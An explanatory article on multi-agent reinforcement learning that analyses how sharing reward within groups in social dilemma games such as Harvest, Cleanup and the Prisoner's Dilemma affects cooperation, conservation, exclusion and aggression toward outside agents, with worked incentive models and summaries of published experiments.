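# Sharing reward within groups of learning agents, and what it does to agents outside the group

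## The games, the three reward rules and the measures

Reward sharing is a way of training several artificial agents together in which one agent's gains also count, in part or in full, as gains for others. Researchers use it mostly to encourage cooperation, since an agent that gains when its neighbour gains has less reason to rob that neighbour. The sharing can cover a whole population or only a group within it. When it covers only a group, experiments have found different effects on the agents outside. The group may shut them out and attack them, help them, or leave them free to take advantage of the group's restraint. A resource that both sides use may survive or collapse.

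The agents in these experiments learn by reinforcement. An agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over millions of steps it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward in the long run. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual simplification when several agents learn at once: each treats the others as part of the environment and does not reason about how they learn. From its point of view, the environment keeps changing as the others improve. An agent becomes aggressive or generous if that behaviour has brought it more reward, not because anyone programmed it to. Sharing changes only the number each agent receives; each still makes its own observations and learns its own policy.

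A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly. Leibo and colleagues state the conditions for two players. Mutual cooperation must yield more reward than mutual defection, cooperating with a defector, or taking turns exploiting each other. There must also be a temptation to defect, through either greed or fear. Greed means that defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it, and fear means that defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with it.

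### Three games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest case and has both temptations. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) uses a version with a benefit b and a cost c, where b > c > 0. Two cooperators earn b − c each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses c and the defector gains b. With b = 5 and c = 1, an agent facing a cooperator gets 4 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If it faces a defector, it gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting earns more in both cases, but two defectors get 0 each, while two cooperators would get 4 each.

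Their experiments repeat this game in a population. The program pairs agents at random, shows each agent its partner's team but not its partner's identity, and has them play one round. An agent can cooperate with its own team and defect on another, so the experiments show very clearly how agents treat outsiders. But the game has no resource to exhaust, and no agent can keep another away from anything.

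In Harvest, agents move about a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they step on. Apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability that an empty spot regrows its apple at each step: 0.05 if three or more apples lie within two moves of it, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one, and zero if there are none. If the neighbouring apples stay in place, a spot with three of them refills after about 20 steps on average, and a spot with one after about 200. A patch that the agents pick bare stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps. Harvesting a renewable resource so fast that it stops regrowing is called depletion. An agent that leaves the last apples standing bears the lost reward alone, and any other agent can eat them.

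The map determines how easily agents can keep others out. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a recent suite of such games, includes three layouts of Harvest. One is an open field. Another puts the apples in two rooms, each with a single entrance that one agent can guard. In the third, called Partnership, each room has two entrances, so two agents must work together to guard it.

Cleanup reverses the problem, because agents must do something useful rather than refrain from something harmful. Apples grow in an orchard, but only if a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, waste appears in the river with probability one half at each step until it covers 40% of the water. Fewer apples grow as waste builds up, and none grow beyond a threshold. Each episode starts just past that threshold, so no agent can eat until one has cleaned. Cleaning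 earns no reward, and the cleaner is away from the orchard while others pick. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), an agent also loses 1 unit of reward each time it cleans.

People who play Cleanup face the same conflict. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports that participants who cleaned more than the rest of their group collected fewer apples than the others, but groups that cleaned more did better.

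The grid games have no payoff table written in advance, so researchers have to measure whether a dilemma exists. The standard tool is the Schelling diagram, which plots what one more agent earns by cooperating and by defecting against the number of other agents who cooperate. Guo and colleagues took cooperators from a population trained on everyone's reward and defectors from a population in which each agent was trained on its own reward, mixed them in different proportions and averaged the results over 30 episodes. They found greed in Cleanup, where apples grow only if there are at least three cleaners, and a defector earns more than a cleaner once enough agents clean. They found fear in Harvest, where an agent did better by defecting when some of the others defected, but better by cooperating when all of them cooperated.

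Not every version of Harvest fits this pattern. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports a two-agent version in which each agent earned about 0.3 per step when both cooperated and about 0.06 when both defected. It classes the game as a Prisoner's Dilemma, which would mean that defecting alone also increases an agent's reward. This matters for outsiders because a single selfish agent among restrained sharers is a lone defector, and whether it benefits depends partly on which version of Harvest it is playing.

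### The beam

Most of these grid games also let agents fire a beam at one another, which researchers call tagging or zapping and use as the main sign of aggression. The effect of a hit varies between papers. In Gathering, an apple-collecting game by Leibo and colleagues, two hits take the target out of play for a while. Harvest descends from the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017), where one hit removes the target for 25 steps. Neither game directly rewards or penalizes any agent for a hit, but the shooter loses a little time and the target loses the apples it would have picked.

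Hughes and colleagues replaced removal with a fine. A hit subtracts 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the shooter's, and the target stays where it is. The Cleanup variant in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* applies the same fine and also removes the target from play for 25 steps.

A time-out beam keeps a competitor off the apples whether or not the competitor learns anything from being hit, while a fining beam does so only if the target learns to stay away. Each hit from a fining beam also destroys reward worth 50 apples. Zapping figures from games with different beams are therefore not directly comparable.

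### Three reward rules

Write xᵢ for what agent i collects itself, apples less any fines. Let N be the number of agents in the population, and let G be the sharing group to which agent i belongs, with |G| members. The three rules are then:

- Individual reward: rᵢ = xᵢ
- Group reward: rᵢ = (1/|G|) × the sum of xⱼ over all j in G
- Population-wide reward: rᵢ = (1/N) × the sum of xⱼ over all N agents

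In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) use all three rules in this form, and also blend them using weights that they call an agent's credo. Other researchers use the sum of the group's rewards instead of the mean. For a fixed group, this does not change which behaviour is best, because the mean is the sum divided by a constant. It does change the size of the rewards the agent learns from, which may affect how well it learns.

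Suppose four agents, A to D, collect 6, 2, 1 and 3 apples. A and B form one pair, C and D another.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples collected | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Individual reward | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Group reward, both pairs share | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Group reward, only A and B share | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Population-wide reward | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Under group reward, C and D are outsiders to the pair A and B, which means that what they collect is not counted in the group's sum. C and D can still affect how much A and B collect, for example by stripping a patch bare or cleaning the river.

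The two rows for group reward differ in the kind of outsider C is. Where both pairs share, C belongs to a rival sharing group. It gains when D gains, and it may come to defend D's apples as well as its own. Radke and colleagues divide all their populations into teams of equal size in both their 2022 and 2023 work, so every outsider has a team of its own. Where only A and B share, C belongs to no group and keeps the full value of whatever it takes.

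Gao and Ventresca (2026) include lone outsiders in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*. They connect agents in a network and, in one condition, add to each agent's reward the rewards of the agents with which it forms a closed triangle. In one five-agent network, three agents form such a triangle and the other two keep their individual rewards. Results about rival teams may not apply to loners, or vice versa, because a loner, unlike a rival team, has nobody with whom to share reward, divide labour or respond to an attack.

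### What researchers measure

Total return is the sum of what all agents collect over an episode. Perolat and colleagues, and Hughes and colleagues after them, divide it by the length of the episode, which only changes the scale. Where the beam carries a fine, total return and apples eaten can differ widely, and Hughes and colleagues report one condition in Harvest in which fines cancelled out much of what the agents had gathered. Total return also doesn't show how reward is distributed, since it stays the same when a group gains 10 and outsiders lose 10. The outsiders' own return is therefore a better measure of spillover, the effect of sharing on agents outside the group. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a test suite that mixes trained agents with strangers, proposes a similar measure.

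Equality is one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of how unevenly a population divides its income. With Rᵢ for agent i's return over the episode, the formula is

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

A value of 1 means that every agent has the same amount. In the example, the differences between agents in apples collected add up to 32 (each pair counts twice), the denominator is 2 × 4 × 12 = 96, and equality is 0.67. The same formula applied to rewards gives 0.83 after both pairs have shared and exactly 1 after population-wide sharing, although each agent has collected the same number of apples as before. Radke and colleagues (2023) compute equality on reward after sharing, so full sharing scores 1 by definition. Their equality figures measure how evenly the training signal is distributed. Only equality in apples collected would show whether some agents eat while others work.

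Sustainability is the average time step at which agents receive positive rewards. If they collect apples at an even pace through 1,000 steps, it is about 500. If they strip the map of apples by step 300, it cannot exceed 300. Guo and colleagues instead count the apples left on the map and, for Cleanup, the river tiles that agents have cleaned. The apple count can mislead because agents trained to be very altruistic sometimes leave apples for others that nobody then picks, so the count is high while returns fall. A high sustainability score doesn't prove restraint either. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses Harvest with a time-out beam, attributes the late recovery of the apples in earlier experiments to agents zapping competitors out of play, which left fewer agents to collect apples.

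Studies measure zapping in at least three ways. Leibo and colleagues divide the number of shots agents fire by the time both players are in the game, since an absent player can neither shoot nor be shot. Gao and Ventresca count each agent's shots per episode. Perolat and colleagues define "peace" as the average number of agents in play at each step, which falls as time-outs rise and so reflects only the shots that hit. None of these three measures records which agent hit which.

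Testing for hostility to outsiders requires counting hits within groups separately from hits across them. Suppose that before any sharing, the four agents land 30 hits on one another at random. Each agent has one partner and two outsiders to hit, so about 10 hits fall within pairs and 20 across them. Now suppose the pairs share reward and the agents land 24 hits, all across pairs. Total hits have fallen by a fifth, but attacks on outsiders have risen by a fifth. The share of hits that fall on outsiders isn't enough to show bias. Before sharing, it was two thirds only because two thirds of the possible targets were outsiders. A fair comparison uses hits per available target, inside the group and outside it. With lone outsiders, it's also necessary to record who hit whom, since the loner may be the one attacking.

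An agent's motive is even harder to determine. Gao and Ventresca point out that a high number of shots does not by itself show whether an agent is a cooperator or a defector. They interpret some frequent shooters as guards who, to their own detriment, punish over-harvesting on behalf of the agents they care about, and others as selfish competitors for the same apples. This is plausible, but they base it on how often each agent fires and how much it earns, without counting which agents it targets.

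## How sharing changes the incentives toward outsiders

An agent's behaviour may not reveal its motive, but researchers choose the reward rule, so they can work out in advance which actions would bring the agent more reward. They can use a simple foraging model to do this for restraint and exclusion, and the Prisoner's Dilemma to do it for helping or refusing to help a particular agent.

### Leaving apples for later

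Suppose N agents forage on an open field. One of them reaches an apple and can eat it now or leave it. If the agent leaves it, the patch later yields g extra apples, which all N agents are equally likely to find. This illustration is much simpler than Harvest, and it assumes for now that no other agent eats the apple in the meantime.

The agent belongs to a sharing group with n members. If it eats the apple, the group has 1 apple. If it leaves the apple, the members later find g × n/N apples between them. The group therefore gains by leaving it when

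g > N/n

With 12 agents and g = 3, the results are:

| Members of the sharing group (n) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g must exceed | 12 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Apples the group finds later | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Apples outsiders find later | 2.75 | 2.25 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Better choice for the group | eat | eat | either | leave | leave |

Leaving the apple always gives the whole population a net gain of 2, but only groups of more than four have a reason to do it. The column for n = 1 matches the standard economic account of over-harvesting. As Perolat and colleagues summarize it, a forager keeps harvesting as long as its own share of the damage is smaller than its gain. Sharing makes an agent count more of the damage, but a group of three still counts only a quarter of it, so it strips the field just as three separate agents would.

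The group of six places no value on outsiders but still helps them, because it can't conserve apples for itself alone, and half of what grows back goes to agents outside the group. Outsiders on individual reward have no reason to do the same, and they may eat an apple the group has left before any more grow from it. If the apple survives with probability q, the condition for restraint becomes qg > N/n, and the group of six needs q to be above two thirds. A large sharing group may therefore give up on restraint if outsiders eat the apples quickly enough.

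Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) derive a condition of the same form in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. In their scheme, each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among all the others. They apply it to a game where players pay into a fund that multiplies each payment by k and splits the result among all N players. Paying in is worthwhile when s < k/N. A member of a sharing group in effect keeps 1/n of its own reward, and substituting s = 1/n and k = g gives g > N/n again.

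On an open field, then, it makes no difference who receives the rest of an agent's reward. An agent that pools with two partners has the same incentive to leave an apple as one that keeps a third of its reward and spreads the rest over all eleven others, because the regrown apples go to everyone equally. Their incentives differ only when they can direct a benefit or a harm at particular agents.

Willis and colleagues also measured how much agents must share before they show restraint, using a seven-agent version of Harvest. They trained agents on individual reward and then made them share progressively more. The agents' combined reward averaged 295 per episode when each kept 33% of its own reward, and 540 when each kept 29%. If the formula held exactly, these results would put g slightly above 2. But the results from before any sharing would put g between 4 and 5, because the condition for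 agents on individual reward is g > N, and populations of two to four agents kept the apples growing while populations of five to seven stripped the map.

No single value of g fits both results. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately began the sharing experiment with agents that had already learned to be selfish. In a separate test, agents that had only ever foraged alone learned restraint with slightly less sharing.

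Another reason is that g isn't constant in Harvest, because apples regrow more slowly as a patch thins out. Taking an apple from a dense patch reduces future growth only slightly, whereas taking the last one ends it. The model is therefore better read as a prediction about when a group stops picking. Larger groups should leave more apples in a thinning patch.

### Keeping outsiders away

Now suppose the group can shut outsiders out of the patch. Its members then find all g apples, instead of g × n/N. Exclusion adds

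g(1 − n/N)

to the value of each apple the group spares, which is exactly what outsiders would have found. For n = 12 it adds nothing, because there are no outsiders.

Excluding outsiders can also lead a group to wait when it would otherwise eat. The group of three gets 1 apple by eating in either setting, but waiting gets it 0.75 apples on the open field and 3 in a closed patch. Perolat and colleagues make the same argument about a resource with a single owner, who has an incentive to protect future growth because nobody else will benefit from it.

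The effect of closing a patch on everyone else depends on the size of the group. If three agents close a patch they would otherwise have stripped, it yields 3 apples instead of 1 for each apple they spare. Total return rises, although outsiders lose access to the patch. A group of six would have conserved the apples anyway, so closing the patch adds no apples and takes 1.5 from outsiders for each one spared. In both cases the apples survive and outsiders are shut out, so a measure of sustainability alone would not distinguish them.

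Some versions of Harvest give agents another reason to keep others away. In the *Gossip Agents* version, apples can't regrow on a tile where an agent is standing, so an outsider can reduce the harvest even if it eats nothing.

The incentive to exclude exists even without sharing, though. Exclusion adds 2.75 per spared apple for a lone agent, 2.25 for a group of three and 1.5 for a group of six. By this measure alone, wider sharing should make exclusion less attractive.

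But an agent guarding the entrance isn't picking apples, and everyone inside benefits from its work whether they help or not. Guarding is therefore a public good within the group, and agents have an incentive to free-ride on it, as they do with cleaning the river in Cleanup.

Suppose three agents share a patch with six apples worth leaving unpicked. If one agent guards the entrance to keep outsiders out, the yield of each apple rises from 1 to 3, a gain of 12 apples. The three agents divide this gain equally, but the guard loses 6 apples that it would otherwise have picked. Under individual reward, the guard gains 4 apples and loses 6, so it leaves the entrance. Under group reward, the group gains 12 and loses 6, so each member's reward rises by 2, which gives the guard a reason to stay.

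How much this matters depends on whether guarding already benefits the agent that does it. Perolat and colleagues compared agents that used the time-out beam with agents that didn't, all on individual reward. After 500 episodes of training, each additional agent that refrained from tagging lowered the returns of both taggers and non-taggers. Tagging then worked like a public good, because it took some agents out of play and left more apples for the rest. After 3,000 episodes, a tagger got more reward than a non-tagger whatever the others did, so selfish agents had enough reason to tag without sharing reward. Group reward should make the most difference where guarding keeps an agent away from the apples for long periods, or where a patch needs two guards at once, as in the Partnership layout.

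The same comparison shows an exception to the claim that excluding agents has no benefit under population-wide reward. Late in training, average return was highest when seven agents refrained from tagging and the others tagged. When agents harvest too fast, removing some of them from play can raise the total return. Agents that share reward across the whole population therefore still have a reason to tag others until they learn to harvest more slowly.

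### Helping and refusing to help

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can treat each partner differently. Cooperating costs it c and gives its partner b, whatever the partner does. In their 2023 work on credo, Radke, Larson and Brecht set the agent's reward as

rᵢ = ψ × (own reward) + φ × (mean reward of its team) + ω × (mean reward of the population)

where the three weights add up to 1. A credo of (1, 0, 0) is individual reward, (0, 1, 0) is group reward and (0, 0, 1) is population-wide reward.

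Consider an agent on group reward that doesn't know which team its partner belongs to. It knows only that the partner is a teammate with probability ν. In their 2022 work, Radke and colleagues conclude that cooperating pays if

ν ≥ 2c/(b + c)

The team reward as they define it, the mean of what all members earn, leads to a different threshold. If the agent cooperates with a teammate, the team gains b − c. If it cooperates with an outsider, the team loses c, and the benefit goes to another team. The size of the team cancels out. Cooperating pays if

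ν(b − c) − (1 − ν)c ≥ 0

which simplifies to

ν ≥ c/b

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, with the chance of meeting a teammate in place of genetic relatedness.

The appendix to the 2022 paper shows where the difference comes from. In its calculation, an agent that cooperates with a teammate who defects receives half of the pair's joint gain, (b − c)/2. An agent that cooperates with an outsider who defects bears the full loss, c, although its teammates would share that loss under the mean team reward. Halving the loss as well leads to c/b.

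With b = 5 and c = 1, the published threshold is 1/3 and the other threshold is 1/5. If there are five teams and the agent is equally likely to meet any of them, ν is 1/5. The agent is then predicted to defect under the published condition but to be indifferent under the other.

The choice of threshold affects how surprising cooperation looks. Radke and colleagues divided 30 agents into teams in six different ways, at three values of b. By their threshold, agents had an incentive to defect in 13 of the 18 cases. With c/b as the threshold, agents have an incentive to defect in only 9 cases, and 3 are ties.

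These agents see their partner's team before they act, so neither threshold describes their choice. In a single round, an agent that maximizes its team's reward should cooperate with every teammate, because the team gains b − c, which is positive, and defect on every outsider, because cooperating only loses the team c. This holds for any b and any ν. In the experiments, many teams also learned to cooperate with outsiders, which one-round incentives can't explain.

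A mixed credo can give an agent a reason to help outsiders. In a population of N with teams of n, the agent values one unit of reward at:

- ψ + φ/n + ω/N if it earns the unit itself
- φ/n + ω/N if a teammate earns it
- ω/N if an outsider earns it

Suppose cooperating gives the partner b and takes c from the agent. Cooperating with a known partner is then worthwhile if b times the weight the agent puts on the partner's reward is at least c times the weight it puts on its own. Take 25 agents in five equal teams, with b = 5 and c = 1, where each agent puts weight ω on the population's reward and the rest on its team's. Cooperating with outsiders is worthwhile if ω is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. Below that, the agent should defect against outsiders, as it would if it were rewarded only for its team's results.

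A little selfishness undermines cooperation more when agents share reward widely. If an agent divides its weight between itself and its team, cooperating with teammates is worthwhile as long as its selfishness, ψ, is no more than about 0.44. If it divides its weight between itself and the whole population, cooperating with anyone stops being worthwhile once ψ is above about 0.14, because each other agent's reward has so little weight.

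Radke and colleagues publish a combined condition for mixed credos when the partner's team is unknown:

φ(ν − 2c/(b + c)) + ω(b − c)/2 ≥ ψc

One step of their derivation rescales the team term but not the other two. With b = 5 and c = 1, this makes the team term a third of what it should be, even on their own assumptions. The error doesn't affect the prediction for an agent on pure group reward, since only the sign of the term matters there, but it can change the prediction for other agents. With ν = 0.5 and a credo of (0.2, 0.8, 0), the left side of the published inequality is 0.13 and the right side is 0.2, which predicts defection. The corrected left side is 0.4, which predicts cooperation.

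This assumes that every agent has the same credo. Suppose teammates A and B collect 6 and 2 apples, but A cares only about itself while B is fully committed to the team. The formula above gives A a reward of 6 and B a reward of 4, which adds up to more than the 8 apples they collected. Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, changed the rule so that each agent draws from the team's pool in proportion to the weight it puts on the team. A then contributes nothing to the pool and draws nothing, and B receives only its own 2 apples. B no longer has a stake in what A earns, so A is effectively an outsider to B.

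### Whether agents can detect the incentive

Agents may not learn an action even when the reward rule makes it worthwhile. Radke and Tilbury point out that when N agents share a reward r equally, each receives r/N. In the foraging model, a group of twelve gains 2 apples by sparing one, but each member's reward rises by only 0.17, and that increase arrives later, mixed with the results of eleven other agents' actions.

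Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, measure how well an agent's action predicts the reward that follows. They compare the range of returns after a particular action with the range across all actions in the same situation. If the two hardly differ, the agent has little to learn from. They find that a team can help by rewarding useful work that would otherwise earn nothing. For example, an agent that cleans a river receives a share of the reward for the apples its teammates are picking at that moment. But as the team grows, agents have more trouble identifying what their own actions contributed, and large teams can do worse than small ones. So although sharing reward across the whole population gives agents the strongest incentive to conserve and to help, it may also make that incentive the hardest to discover.

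### Indifference and hostility

An agent on individual reward gives everyone else's reward a weight of zero. Group reward raises the weight on its partners' reward and leaves the weight on outsiders' reward at zero, so the agent now counts its partners' gains from an attack as well as its own. Suppose the shooter loses 1 apple by firing, and the shot frees 3 apples that the shooter and two partners divide equally. The shooter breaks even under individual reward, but under group reward the pool gains 2 apples.

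When a group gives outsiders' rewards zero weight, harming an outsider is worthwhile only if the group gains something from it. Gao and Ventresca use the fining beam, which takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from its target's. Hitting a partner therefore lowers the group's pooled reward by 51, while hitting an outsider lowers it by only 1, because the outsider's loss isn't counted. The group gains overall if keeping the outsider away saves it more than one apple, and loses if the outsider was no threat or comes straight back.

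A negative weight on outsiders' reward would give the group a reason to harm them even when it gained nothing else. Suppose the group's reward is its own total minus w times the outsiders' total. Even a hit that frees no apples then adds 50w − 1 to the group's reward, so it is worthwhile for any w above 0.02. In zero-sum contests between two teams, such as capture the flag, w = 1 because one team gains exactly what the other loses. Radke and colleagues explicitly distinguish their teams from those in such contests.

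The sign of the weight on outsiders' reward also affects whether the group leaves apples uneaten. On the open field, the group of six leaves an apple because it will find 1.5 later. Outsiders will also find 1.5, but a group that gives them zero weight ignores this. If the weight is −w, the group subtracts 1.5w from the value of leaving the apple. Once w is above a third, it eats the apple and leaves the outsiders with nothing.

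Attacks that don't benefit the attacker, such as those made when apples are plentiful or the target is far from them, aren't reliable evidence that a learning agent puts a negative weight on the target's reward. The agents of Perolat and colleagues, all trained on individual reward, learned to tag each other when apples were scarce and kept doing so as apples became more plentiful. Some of the later tagging may still have benefited the attacker by leaving fewer agents to harvest the apples, and some may have been a habit left over from scarcity. None of the three reward rules puts a negative weight on anyone's reward, so if agents trained under them attack outsiders for no benefit, the cause must lie in how they learned.

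## The two baselines: reward for oneself and reward for everyone

Incentives alone don't determine what agents will learn. Experiments at the two extremes, individual reward and population-wide reward, are the baselines for judging reward sharing within a group.

### Competing for apples that always come back

In Gathering, two agents collect apples, and each apple reappears a fixed number of steps after an agent eats it. Eating quickly can't deplete the supply, so the game tests rivalry without also testing conservation. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a tagged agent stayed out of play. In each setting, they trained agents on individual reward for 40 million steps and measured how often the agents fired their tagging beams.

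Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a tag kept the rival away for longer. When apples reappeared faster than one agent could eat them, agents didn't learn to attack, because removing the rival gained them nothing. These differences emerged early in training. If the rate of fire changed with further training, it almost always rose.

The more capable learners were also more aggressive. Agents with larger neural networks fired more, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival, whereas picking apples hardly depends on what the rival does. Agents that gave more weight to future reward also fired more, probably because an attack brings reward only later, when the shooter has the apples to itself.

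Leibo and colleagues then matched aggressive agents from the scarce settings with peaceful ones from the plentiful settings. Most of the resulting games that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive agents took turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got.

### Twelve agents and a supply that can collapse

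Perolat and colleagues made it possible for agents to deplete the apples. An agent training alone on a small map learned to harvest at a pace the apples could sustain, which showed that the learning algorithm could solve the task. Twelve agents on a larger map, each rewarded individually and equipped with a time-out beam, went through phases the paper calls naivety, tragedy and maturity.

For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered, ate the apples they came across and left enough for the rest to regrow. They found no use for the beam and largely stopped firing it. But they also got better at finding dense patches and began to strip the map of apples. At the worst point, no apples remained by about halfway through an episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as when they moved at random.

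Returns began to recover around episode 1,500, once the agents had learned to tag one another. With fewer agents active, the apples lasted, and total return eventually rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, agents still ran out of apples before the end of many episodes.

### Territory and inequality

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, to see whether it would keep the others out of part of the map. It learned to patrol a small area and tag any agent that entered. This preserved the apples there, and the agent collected more than the others, who roamed over most of the map and depleted it.

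In another experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and the walls differed across four maps. On two maps, each walled region had a single entrance. A third map had two more entrances to each region, and a fourth had no interior walls. Returns were more unequal on the single-entrance maps, where the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up if all the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region had denser apples. With extra entrances or no interior walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

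These comparisons link easier exclusion to greater inequality. The link to sustainability comes from the experiment with one armed agent, which had an advantage no agent has in an ordinary game.

Figures from a two-agent version of Harvest show all three effects together. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* gives each agent's average reward per step, including a small time penalty:

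| | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sometimes wait for apples to regrow, neither stuns | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Only the first stuns and harvests freely | 0.9 | −0.01 | 0.89 |
| Both stun and harvest everything | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

When one agent keeps the other stunned, total reward is almost 50% higher than when both cooperate, and the agent doing the stunning gets all of it. A single harvester evidently does not deplete the apples, so exclusion in this version of Harvest harms the excluded agent but not the population as a whole. The payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the game fails one of the conditions that Leibo and colleagues set for a social dilemma. Two agents that took turns excluding each other would average about 0.45 each, more than the 0.3 they get by cooperating.

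### Selfish agents that never recover

Later experiments don't always reproduce the recovery. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) returns to the commons game with agents that receive individual reward and learn through PPO, a widely used algorithm that updates a policy only from that policy's own recent experience. These agents consistently ended up over-harvesting and didn't recover. Algorithms that can also learn from earlier policies' experience behaved differently in the long run. Perolat and colleagues used an algorithm of that kind, so the late recovery may depend partly on how agents learn.

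The beam may matter as well. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used a version of Harvest in which agents could fine one another but not remove one another from play. Groups of five on individual reward finished with a total return of about 400 per episode, which is what they would get by collecting apples as fast as possible. Apples in the densest patches also grew back twice as fast in the game by Perolat and colleagues as in the version by Hughes and colleagues. Nobody yet knows which of these many differences prevents the recovery.

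When agents deplete a shared resource without excluding one another from it, they end up almost equally poor. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained selfish agents in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest that divides the apples into separate patches. Total return averaged 588 per episode and equality was 0.90. Equality in Harvest can therefore be high even when the agents have ruined the resource.

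Results in Cleanup depend heavily on the number of agents. The selfish groups of five in both of these papers earned roughly nothing, because hardly anyone cleaned. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) reports that with only two agents on individual reward, one learned to clean and the other free-rode in all ten runs. A lone cleaner in a pair competes with one other agent for the apples it makes possible, rather than with four.

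### Why sharing with everyone makes shooting unnecessary

As the foraging model showed, shutting others out adds nothing under population-wide reward unless it protects future growth. It does seem to protect growth in the two-agent game above. If the agents pooled their rewards, each would get about 0.45 when one stunned the other and only 0.3 when both harvested with occasional waiting. But a partner on the same pooled reward also gains by staying away from the apples, so it can do so without being shot, which saves the harvester the time it would have spent aiming.

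The altruistic agents that McKee and colleagues trained in HarvestPatch behaved much like this. Each agent received its own reward, rather than a pooled sum, minus a penalty that grew as the split of reward between itself and the others moved away from a target. For altruists, the target was for all reward to go to others. Their total return averaged 1,553 per episode, more than two and a half times that of the selfish agents, but equality fell from 0.90 to 0.29, as most of the altruists held back from eating and a few ate.

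McKee and colleagues also examined one population whose members had different targets. Agents with more altruistic targets were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch and stayed farther from other agents. Spreading out protected the patches as territories do, without agents having to defend borders.

The total return can be high even when one agent takes most of the apples. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), which studies agents with preferences about one another's rewards, one training method produced the highest total return in Harvest, 657 apples. A single agent took about 560 of them, or 85%, and the poorest got less than one. Another method produced only 416 apples, but its poorest agent got 8.

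Wei and colleagues tested strict population-wide reward by giving each of two agents the mean of both agents' rewards. In Harvest, the pair earned 0.58 per step, compared with 0.49 for a pair on individual reward. Both pairs had eaten nearly all the apples by the end of the episode. Full sharing gave the agents more reason to spare apples, but they didn't learn to do so.

Wei and colleagues also designed a rule that gave the other agent's future reward more weight than an agent's own and favoured an even split. A pair trained on this rule harvested better on the same map, earning 0.72 per step and collecting apples steadily throughout the episode. The researchers used only one random seed for each rule in this comparison, so the size of the gaps is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that population-wide reward guarantees conservation.

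### Agents that leave the work to others

When agents share reward, one of them can do little and still receive the reward. Researchers call this the lazy-agent problem. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) attributes it to agents' inability to work out what they contribute to a joint reward, which can make some of them complacent. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes how exploration can also cause it. Once one agent has learned something useful, another agent's trial and error can interfere and lower the shared reward, so the second agent learns to do nothing.

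In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) found that this kind of idleness lowers a team's performance in fully cooperative tasks. They estimated whether each agent's observations had a causal connection with the team's reward and penalized agents for which they found none. This improved both the team's performance and the agents' individual skills.

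In social dilemmas, it's harder to tell whether sharing causes the idleness. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean fail, with ten runs for each reward rule. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode:

| | Individual reward | Population-wide reward |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with one cleaner and one free-rider | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
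| Cleaning actions per step, both agents | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Reward per step, both agents | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Equality in reward before sharing | 0.34 | 0.06 |

One agent free-rides in every run under both rules, so sharing can't be the cause. Sharing did change the cleaner's behaviour. Under individual reward, the cleaner has to leave the river to pick apples for itself, but under pooled reward it receives half the reward from whatever its partner picks, so it can keep cleaning. The pair earned 50% more under pooled reward, and the agent that never cleaned picked almost all the apples.

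That agent still helped the pair by picking apples, but the division of labour was inefficient. Under the rule that combined altruism with fairness, both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs. These pairs cleaned only slightly more in total than the pairs on population-wide reward, at 0.30 actions per step, and earned 0.31 per step. The pairs on population-wide reward earned about 42% less.

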